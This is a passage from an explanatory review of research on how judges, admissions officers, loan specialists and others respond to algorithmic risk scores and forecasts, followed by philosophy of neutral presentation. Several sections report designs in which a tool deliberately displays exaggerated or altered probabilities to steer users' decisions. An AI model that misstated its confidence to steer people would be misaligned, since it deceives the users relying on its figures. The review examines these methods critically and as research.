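A separate check supports the main finding. Some people arrested for minor offences scored zero on the checklist, so any judge could see that they were low-risk. Even in these cases, the rate of release without bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation probably gave judges no new information about these defendants' risk.

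### Cover for mistakes

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. After the law took effect, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended the release.

A simplified version of her model shows how this changes the threshold. Suppose a judge counts the blame for a crime by someone released without bail as 10, and the harm of keeping a person in jail as 2. Money bail keeps half of defendants in jail because they can't pay, so the average harm from setting it is 1. The judge will set bail if the chance of a crime is above 1/10, or 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%. The judge would then set bail for a defendant with a 15% chance of committing a crime before the law but not after it, even though the judge's estimate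 of the risk hasn't changed. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the recommendation instead makes it worse to go against advice and be wrong, but the threshold moves in the same direction.

Other evidence also suggests that blame matters to judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Albright also quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of ignoring a computer's warning: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk".

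However, Albright infers the motive from the decisions, since the court records don't show why judges decided as they did or what the officer said on the phone. A judge might have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's view of how to balance liberty against safety. Another might have followed it to avoid giving a reason for overriding it, though she notes that a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. All of these explanations involve a change in the threshold, but they would have different implications for a private company's chatbot, which has no legal authority and may offer its users little protection from blame.

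According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, an earlier version of Albright's study found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### Admissions officers and their scores

The same paper reports an experiment in which admissions officers at a highly selective American university hardly responded to the score they saw. The university received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. The researchers trained two models to predict whether it would admit each applicant, one on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers chose at random which model's score to show.

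The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, sometimes by several points. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. When the scores were five points apart, showing the higher one appeared to help applicants who scored higher on the first model and to hurt those who scored higher on the second.

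The effect of 0.42 percentage points is much smaller than Albright's, but the university admits very few applicants. Among those the models disagreed about, it admitted about 4.0% when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one, a proportional increase of about a tenth. The confidence interval extends to an increase of about one point, or roughly a quarter, so the experiment rules out a large effect in percentage points but not a moderate proportional one. However, the estimate was slightly negative for applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a much better chance of admission.

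The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of two explanations accounts for this result. Officers may have given the scores little weight in general, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but this would happen even if officers ignored it, because applications that a model scores highly also tend to impress human readers.

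The university had introduced the scores to help officers decide which applications to read first. The experiment varied the scores but not their format. Every officer saw a number from 1 to 10, with no recommendation. The experiment therefore can't show what officers would have done if the screen had said "admit", or if they had seen no score.

### A randomised trial of a bail tool

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether judges saw a tool's output. From 2017 to 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases and no printout in odd-numbered ones. The printout contained risk scores and a bail recommendation. The main alternative to cash bail was a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

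The early results suggested that the tool had almost no influence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 defendants with the printout and 705 of 943 without it, or about 75% in both groups.

Later analyses found that this average combined changes in opposite directions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated data to compare each decision with the tool's recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it. Judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without the printout and 76% with it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which reports the final results, also shows modest shifts towards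 the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not.

A second trial tested the same tool in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions in 9,855 cases. The table shows how often judges did what the tool recommended, calculated from the published counts from both trials.

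| Judges who did what the tool recommended | Tool's output hidden | Tool's output shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County, release without bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, release without bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, cash bail | 85% | 84% |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose by about six points in both places. In Dane County, judges became more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the changes roughly cancelled out. In Utah, judges had already been much harsher than the tool recommended, so nearly all of the change was towards release. Overall, the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

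This makes the trials seem more consistent with the Kentucky study. Kentucky's judges had also been much harsher than the recommendations they began to receive, so they had a lot of room to become more lenient. In Utah, the release rate among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing rose by about two-fifths, close to Albright's estimate. But judges in both trials received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trials can't show how much of the change came from better information about risk and how much from being told what to do.

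### Why some professionals respond more than others

| Setting | What changed | How people decided | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky | Recommendation added to a risk level | Phone call lasting minutes | Large move towards leniency |
| Dane County | Scores and recommendation added | Hearing with lawyers | Small moves in both directions |
| Utah | Scores and recommendation added | Paper file, no hearing | Clear move towards leniency |
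| University | One score replaced another | Review of the whole application | No detectable change |

The three courts used explicit recommendations and the university did not, which fits the idea that recommendations change decisions more than scores do. However, only the Kentucky study isolates the effect of the recommendation. Albright cites two other cases that support the idea. Release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people, but the risk predictions changed at the same time. In a study of sentencing guidelines, arithmetic mistakes that made the recommended sentences too high or too low also affected the actual sentences.

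Fear of personal blame could also explain much of the difference. A judge may face public anger for releasing one defendant, but few people would ever learn that an admissions officer had rejected a promising applicant, so the officer has little need for a higher score as protection from criticism. None of these studies randomly varied how much blame people would face, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

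The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. Kentucky's judges had only minutes to decide, which may have made a ready-made answer attractive. But the admissions officers were also busy, because applications had increased, and the researchers point out that the officers didn't rely on the score as hurried participants do in laboratory experiments.

The two trials give little support for the idea that a tool matters less when people have plenty of other information. Agreement with the tool rose by about the same amount in Dane County, where judges could hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, as in Utah, where they had a police statement, the charges and whatever criminal history they looked up. This comparison is only suggestive, because the counties differed in many other ways. Admissions officers also had far more to read than either group of judges.

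Expertise doesn't have a consistent effect either, and whether ignoring a tool shows good judgement can vary by workplace. At a child-welfare hotline, trained staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of bail judges in one setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than leaving the decisions to judges.

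### From the laboratory to the workplace

Changes in decisions don't always lead to different results. In Dane County, 28% of defendants whose judges saw the printout were arrested for new offences, compared with 27% of the others, and the tool didn't change how long people spent in jail. Griffin and colleagues suggest that this was because the scores were poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones, and because bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of people. A laboratory experiment that measures only choices wouldn't reveal either problem.

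Field trials can also mismeasure a tool's effect. A judge who sees the tool's printout in every second case may start to apply its reasoning to the other cases, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how assigning cases differently among several judges would change the estimated effect. The estimate can therefore depend on how a trial assigns cases, even when the assignment is random.

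The courts also recorded what judges decided but not how likely they thought a new crime was. These studies therefore can't separate changes in judges' beliefs about risk from changes in how much risk they would accept, which Green and Chen's laboratory study tried to do. The Kentucky study comes closest, because the recommendation changed while the prediction stayed the same.

None of this field evidence tests whether professionals respond differently to words, percentages, frequencies or confidence displays. Much of it also concerns checklists and simple scores rather than AI forecasts, and the surveys of Indian farmers who received AI monsoon forecasts had no control group. A court could provide some of the missing evidence by printing the recommendation on half of the forms and only the risk scores on the other half. If it also asked judges to estimate the risk themselves in a sample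 of cases, their answers could help show whether the recommendation changed their beliefs about the risk or the level of risk at which they act.

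## Should a tool alter its forecast to improve decisions?

People often give a forecast less weight than it deserves. Suppose a tool calculates a 20% chance of a freeze, and this figure already accounts for everything the road manager knows. She averages it with her own estimate of 10%, arrives at 15%, and leaves the road untreated because her threshold for salting is 16.7%. That costs $200 more on average than salting. If the tool falsely displayed 30%, she would arrive at the correct figure of 20% and salt the road.

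The same adjustment can harm someone else. On a night with a 15% chance, the tool would have to display 20% for the manager to believe 15%. A colleague who takes forecasts at face value would then salt the road and spend $100 more on average than necessary. The designer therefore has to predict how each user will respond, and users may respond differently once they learn about the adjustment. Some researchers have studied whether messages that leave out detail but remain true can provide the same benefit. The evidence for those is better, though it comes from fairly special conditions.

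### Overstating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested deliberate exaggeration in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, judged whether an online comment was sarcastic, or guessed someone's income level from census data. They marked their answer and how sure they were on a single sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice presented as the AI's was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

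In a first round, people changed their answers only about half the time after receiving advice. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make final answers most accurate without ever switching the recommended answer. The best change made the advice look more confident, so even a slight preference for one answer appeared fairly firm.

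New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved final answers on nearly all tasks. Among 100 British participants, who did only the painting and city tasks, it raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

This result was easier to achieve because the advice was more accurate than the participants. On their own, they were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. Almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped, and the gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. Overstated confidence hurt people in Li and colleagues' city-guessing experiment, perhaps because the AI there was less accurate and nobody had fitted its inflated scores to the way users behaved.

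Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. The researchers also assumed that people's responses to advice stay the same over time.

### Correcting for probability weighting

A milder alteration tries to make a number count for as much as it should. According to prospect theory, people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The usual formula for the weight that a probability *p* carries in a decision is

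*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values of γ distort the probability more. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, a stated 90% carries a weight of about 71%, and a tool would have to display about 99% for the forecast to carry a weight of 90%.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, propose displaying whichever figure leads people to give the forecast the right weight. They use a γ of 0.71, the value an international survey found for Americans. The table shows the correction's effect at that value.

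| Calculated chance | Weight if displayed unchanged | Figure that carries the right weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 97.0% |

The last column comes from inverting the formula numerically. The paper instead gives an approximate inverse, which works well for low and moderate probabilities but fails for high ones. It converts 90% into 99.8%, and anything above about 91% into more than 100%.

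A road manager who weights probabilities this way would start to salt when the forecast reached about 10%, even if her only goal were to minimize average cost. On a night with a 12% chance, she would spend $280 more than necessary on average. The corrected display would show her 6%, and she would not salt.

The researchers tested the correction in two experiments. In one, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and earned small bonuses for good decisions. They could revise their ratings after seeing a model's estimate of the probability that the borrower would repay. Different groups saw the model's raw probabilities, calibrated ones, or corrected versions of either. A control group saw forecasts unrelated to the outcomes.

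Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the forecasts. Calibration with the correction significantly raised the correlation between the two in both experiments. People reported similar trust in every version except the control, which they trusted less.

A higher correlation is weak evidence of better decisions. The correction pushes numbers towards 0% and 100%, and more widely spread forecasts tend to produce a higher correlation even if people respond to each number as before. Nizri and colleagues also treat the weights as the chances people perceive. But someone may know what 90% means and still prefer certainty so strongly that she acts as if the chance were 79%. Showing her 97% would give her a false belief to offset her attitude to risk.

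### When users find out

Exaggerating a forecast improves decisions only while people take the number at face value. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimated how accuracy would change once they stopped, using data from an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. A designer who expected people's responses to stay the same would display 100% whenever the AI put the chance of truth at 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. The designer would predict 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for honest probabilities. Once users understood that "100%" could mean anything from 75% upwards, estimated accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

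This is a calculation, not an experiment, and the last two figures are almost the same. The main result is that the benefit disappears. Users who see through the exaggeration get less precise information than an honest forecast would give them, because the tool reports many different probabilities as the same number.

The correction for probability weighting gives every probability its own displayed figure, so a user who learned that 97% meant 90% would lose no information. But she would presumably go back to weighting 90% as 79%, and the correction would stop working.

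People who discover that a tool has altered its forecast may also trust it less, as participants in Li and colleagues' study did when they learned that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated.

Users may learn something from an altered display even if they never find out it was altered. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 novices who estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised with feedback, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

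Only the group that saw the understated probabilities became better calibrated when working alone. Their calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other groups barely changed. The share of their answers that were at most 10% or at least 90% fell from almost half to under 40%. They seem mostly to have learned to be less sure of themselves, since they did not become clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time must give probabilities near 0% or 100% for most images, so novices see few examples of doubt to learn from.

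The best display for an immediate decision may be a poor one for training the user. Exaggerated confidence helped participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study accept good advice, but *As Confidence Aligns* found that an AI's displayed confidence has a lasting influence on people's confidence in themselves. A tool that exaggerates could therefore leave users too sure of their own judgement when they have to decide without it.

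### Messages that are true but less detailed

Coarsening replaces a detailed probability with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%". This can help people decide better, even though it gives them less information. Suppose the road manager again averages each forecast with her own estimate of 10%, but the tool now tells her only whether the chance is above or below 16.7%. She knows from experience that the chance averages 40% on "above" nights and 6% on "below" nights. When she sees "above", she averages 40% and 10%, gets 25%, and salts the road. When she sees "below", she gets 8% and leaves it unsalted.

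She now makes the right choice on the night with a 20% chance of a freeze, which she got wrong at the start of this section. The message groups that night with others when a freeze is much more likely, which is enough to overcome her habit of discounting forecasts. She overestimates that night's risk by 5 percentage points, although nothing in the message is false.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, develop this idea mathematically. They allow people to misjudge information in almost any way, as long as a higher AI estimate never makes them less inclined to act. If the designer knew what each user had already seen, and the user combined the evidence wrongly, some two-category message would always do better than the full probability. Designers seldom know that much, so Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend an approximation: a cut-off at the point where someone who had only the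 AI's estimate would change their decision. For a user who follows the cost-loss rule, this cut-off is *C*/*L*.

They tested the recommendation on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist approved or rejected 50 simplified versions of real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
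| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Specialists did 4 percentage points better with the 50% cut-off than with the full probability, and 6 points better than with no AI. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the 4-point gap to 2.9 points, which is still statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the cut-off than with the full probability. The 2-point advantage of the full probability over no AI could be due to chance.

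The specialists also estimated each applicant's chance of repaying, and most approved applicants when their estimate was above 50%, which was the correct threshold given how the researchers paid them. Their mistakes came mostly from inaccurate estimates, because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The coarse message probably helped by improving their estimates rather than by changing how much risk they accepted.

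Coarsening looked especially good in this experiment partly because the specialists knew nothing that the AI did not. The AI had every detail on the application, and following it every time would have made 82% of decisions correct. Specialists could only do worse by overruling it. A real loan officer may have met the applicant or heard that a local factory is closing, and a message that persuades her to follow the AI more often may also stop her from acting on what she knows.

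The other feature is that everyone had the same goal. A correct approval and a correct rejection earned the same bonus, so 50% was the right cut-off for everyone. Suppose instead that a default costs a lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The lender should then approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 5/6, or about 83%. On average, a loan with a 60% chance of repayment would lose 1.4 times the profit on a good loan, while one with a 90% chance would make money. Both chances are "above 50%", so that description would not help the lender tell the loans apart. A single recommendation creates the same problem for farmers with different thresholds.

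Messages using the other two cut-offs, 30% and 70%, were also truthful, but they left specialists no more accurate than having no AI. Specialists were not good at choosing a cut-off themselves, either. When asked which they would want, many chose one above 50%. When asked to choose a type of help, 46% wanted the full probability, 30% a two-category message and 23% no AI.

### When people know something the AI does not

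The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested coarsening on people who could add their own information. Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia and could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

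Their method depends on one curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing the AI give a statement probability *x* of being true. They estimated it from the answers of 1,501 people who saw the AI's full probability. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own searches helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI.

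The shape of the curve indicates whether merging forecasts would help. According to the estimates, people are right 73% of the time when they see 24% and 79% of the time when they see 81%, an average of 76%. If these two forecasts were equally common and the tool merged them, it would have to display about 53%, and people would be right less than 65% of the time. In general, merging two equally common forecasts loses accuracy if

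*V*((*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2) < (*V*(*x*₁) + *V*(*x*₂))/2.

A curve that bends upwards throughout meets this condition for every pair, and the estimated curve bent upwards almost everywhere. The researchers therefore predicted that no truthful merging would beat showing the full probability. They also predicted that a three-level "stoplight" would do almost as well, because three straight lines fit the curve well.

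A second experiment, with 2,000 new participants, tested these predictions. The stoplight displayed one of three percentages, 24%, 57% or 81%, and no colours.

| Who decided, and what people saw | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| People, with no AI estimate for the statement | 68.9% |
| People, with the full probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three percentages | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the full probability | 74.9% |
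| AI when confident, otherwise people with no AI estimate | 74.7% |

Coarsening neither helped nor hurt these fact-checkers. The larger improvement came from letting the AI decide the cases in which it was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues think this differs from the loan result because their participants had useful information of their own. They repeated their calculation for a designer who wanted people to agree with the AI, which is the right aim when the AI knows everything those people know. The best display was then a two-category message with a cut-off just above 50%, very close to the one that worked for the loan specialists. This supports their explanation well, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No" before the cut-off and may have read it partly as a recommendation, while the fact-checkers saw only percentages.

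People in this experiment underused the AI mostly because they overrated their own information. The researchers estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's reluctance to believe the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An exaggerated forecast might outweigh a user's misplaced confidence in a quick web search, but it would not correct that confidence.

Newer models bring fact-checking closer to the conditions of the loan experiment. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly alone. People who saw its full probability and made every decision would be right 83.0% of the time. Giving people only the 14% of statements on which they would be expected to do better than the model would raise the total to 86.7%. These estimates depend on people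 responding to a given percentage in the same way whichever model produces it. If they do, how the forecast is displayed now matters less for this task than who makes the decision.

### Fitting the forecast to the user's own judgement

A calibrated forecast can also mislead when combined with the user's own beliefs. In the earlier example about withholding advice, the nights with a 20% forecast really had a 10% chance of a freeze under cloud and a 30% chance under a clear sky. If the manager thinks cloud makes a freeze more likely, she will be more inclined to salt on cloudy nights than on clear ones, although only the clear nights warrant it.

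Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez call a forecast human-aligned if this never happens, so that an event is never less likely when the AI's confidence and the user's confidence are both at least as high. They measure departures from this by the largest value of

*P*(event given *a* and *h*) − *P*(event given *a*′ and *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

Here *a* and *a*′ are levels of the AI's confidence, and *h* and *h*′ are levels of the user's. In the example, the AI gives 20% on both kinds of night and the manager is more worried on the cloudy ones, so the error is 30% − 10%, or 20 points. If a user relies more on predictions with higher confidence, a larger error means her decisions may fall further short of the best ones, even if she is rational.

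The remedy is to calibrate the forecast separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The manager would first record how worried she was. The tool would then display 10% on the nights she was worried and 30% on the nights she wasn't. Both figures would be accurate, and they would give her more information than "20%" did.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than players in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage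 points.

That comparison exaggerates what a designer could achieve, because the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In a fairer test, they kept the worst-aligned group's cards and used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI's confidence. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The method is truthful and seems to work, but the benefit so far is small given that the tool has to ask users for their own estimate every time.

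### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Is the message true? | What the designer must know about users | What happens once users know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerated confidence | No | How much they discount advice | The gain disappears, according to one estimate |
| Correction for probability weighting | No, though it aims at a correct impression | How they weight probabilities | Untested, but it would probably stop working |
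| Coarsening | Yes, with detail left out | Which threshold they share | It still works, because the loan specialists knew the rule |
| Human-aligned calibration | Yes | How confident they are before they see the forecast | It does not rely on secrecy |

For a tool that people use repeatedly, the last column should count most. The two false displays produced their gains in experiments where researchers did not tell participants about the alteration. In the loan experiment, the researchers explained the cut-off and how well the AI performed with it, and specialists could look this up again at any time. If explaining an adjustment to users would destroy its effect, the designer has to hope that they never compare the tool's figures with what happened, which weather forecasters could hardly rely on.

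Coarsening still requires the right cut-off, and a public forecast serves people with many different thresholds. A tool could set a separate cut-off for each user. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing each specialist's cut-off from their past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. But past decisions reflect a user's mistakes as well as their priorities. Since many specialists also chose cut-offs that didn't suit their own pay, it might be safer to ask users how bad each kind of mistake would be for them and calculate the cut-off from that.

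The road manager would enter $1,000 and $6,000 and see whether tonight's chance was above or below 16.7%. She could open the exact percentage whenever she noticed something the tool might have missed. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it might fail if users opened the percentage every night and went back to discounting it.

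## Can a forecast be presented neutrally, and should it be?

Most forecasts reach people in a form that somebody else chose. That form may be neutral in one sense but not in another, so forecasters who say they present their figures neutrally and leave the decision to the user, as many would, could mean several things.

### Three meanings of neutrality

A presentation has a neutral aim if the forecaster did not choose it to make a particular action more likely. Choosing it for that reason is called steering. A presentation has a neutral effect if people would have made the same decision with an equivalent format, such as a frequency instead of a percentage. A presentation is faithful to the user if it leads her to the decision that fits her considered trade-off, meaning the balance of cost and risk she would endorse if she knew the facts and had time to think.

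Suppose the road has a 20% chance of freezing tonight. The manager would agree on reflection that a freeze costs her six times as much as salt, so her considered threshold for salting is 16.7%, and tonight's risk is above it. But suppose she also reacts to wording, as some clinicians did in the case of Mr Jones, so she salts when she reads "20 nights in 100" but not when she reads "20%".

| What happens | Neutral aim? | Neutral effect? | Faithful to the user? |
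| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forecaster writes "20%" out of habit, and she leaves the road | Yes | No | No |
| The forecaster writes "20 nights in 100" to make her salt, and she does | No | No | Yes |
| The forecaster writes "20%" out of habit, but she is too busy tonight to act on either wording | Yes | Yes | No |

A forecaster with no agenda can therefore serve the manager worse than one who steers her. Neutral effect is hard to achieve, because many experiments have found that equivalent formats lead to different decisions. It also gives little guidance when two formats lead to different decisions, since the difference alone doesn't show which is biased. Users presumably care most that a display is faithful to them, but a forecaster can seldom check this. Some users may not even have a settled trade-off. In the survey by Morss and colleagues, people chose protection about equally often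 whether it cost $10,000 or $20,000.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated for more than seventy years whether scientists can report even a plain finding without judging what is at stake. Richard Rudner argued that they can't in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Earlier critics had pointed out that values affect which problems scientists study, but defenders of neutrality could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner wanted to show that values are part of the scientific method itself. His reasoning, now known as the argument from inductive risk, goes as follows:

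1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argues that we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The reasoning behind the cost-loss rule makes this precise. If wrongly accepting a claim does harm *A* and wrongly rejecting it does harm *R*, accepting it does less harm on average when its probability is above *A*/(*A* + *R*). If wrongly approving the drug would be 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should be at least 99.9% sure of the claim before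 accepting it. If passing bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough.

The same formula applies when a forecaster decides whether to tell the road manager "no freeze tonight". A wrong "no freeze" causes her an avoidable loss of $5,000, while a wrong "freeze" wastes $1,000 of salt. The forecaster should therefore say "no freeze" only when at least 83.3% sure, and must know the manager's costs to calculate that threshold.

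In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a claim involves judging how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject claims at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine, which a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. Suppose tests show a 99% chance that the batch is free from active virus, but the doctor needs to be 99.9% sure and the vet only 95%. No single verdict suits both, because accepting the batch would be wrong for the doctor and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone else.

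Jeffrey says the scientist can either give both users the probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision about the vaccine for each of them. His answer resembles the argument for giving odds to farmers who have different thresholds for acting.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a 99% chance has still accepted a hypothesis, that the chance is 99%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

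A forecaster who publishes "20%" has judged that estimate accurate enough to publish. If the right figure could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the estimate is good enough for an orchard grower who acts at 5%, but not for a road manager who acts at 16.7%. Whether to spend another hour improving it therefore depends on whose decision matters. Rudner is right that a forecaster who gives probabilities still makes value judgments. But those judgments have much less influence than in a yes-or-no forecast, where the forecaster's view of how bad each kind of error would be determines which answer people hear.

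Philosophers still disagree about how much of the argument is sound. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, uses theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, imagines an ideal scientist who knows all the available evidence and reasons without bias. Dressel concludes that this scientist could make scientific choices without weighing their effects on the outside world, but sometimes ought to weigh them.

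### Categories and hedges

Even scientists who have a probability in mind often have to report it in some other form. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele, 2012) extends Rudner's argument to the forms that advisers use, such as standard categories of likelihood. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "unlikely" covers chances up to 33% and "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. A scientist who puts a chance at between 30% and 36% has to choose between the two categories. If politicians are more likely to act on "about as likely as not", the choice depends partly on whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger.

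*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. They can report a range, give several models' results, or state a conditional, such as "if we accept this risk of error, then the chemical is harmful". If they know very little, they can say so. With enough hedging, Betz argues, a claim becomes as secure as facts politicians already rely on, such as that coal burns. He imagines a frank scientist who tells politicians which consequences of a policy are possible and which can be ruled out, and lets them decide how much risk to accept.

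Betz gives two reasons for presenting findings neutrally. In a democracy, legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals. In private life, people would lose some autonomy if the findings they relied on contained hidden moral assumptions. He points to the IPCC's guidance to its authors as a model. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, with a suggested kind of statement for each.

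John (2015) objects in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Hedging also makes a forecast less useful to the user. "It is possible that the road will freeze tonight" is true on most winter nights and gives the manager nothing to compare with her threshold. A more informative forecast is more likely to be wrong, so someone has to decide how much risk of error the extra information is worth.

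A hedge that keeps a claim true can still influence the reader. People typically read "possible" as about a 37% chance. A forecaster who believes the chance of a freeze is 20%, but says only that it is "possible", could therefore cause more road salting than one who gives the number.

Betz acknowledges in a footnote that value-free advice might lead to worse decisions, but says critics have given little detailed evidence of this and calls for more research. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, loan specialists did better with a two-category message than with the full probability. This is some evidence for the worry, at least where everyone has the same threshold.

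Advisers also influence decisions before anyone asks them for a probability. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, describes a "neutral advisor ideal", in which experts supply value-free information and politicians make the decisions. He points out that in practice scientists also help decide which problems deserve attention, suggest policies, and provide simplified scenarios and analogies. A freeze forecast involves similar choices. Someone defined the event as a temperature of 32°F or below, set the period at one night and chose to cover the whole town. A manager whose screen offers "salt" and "don't salt" may never think of salting only the bridges, however carefully the percentage is worded.

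### From unavoidable influence to steering

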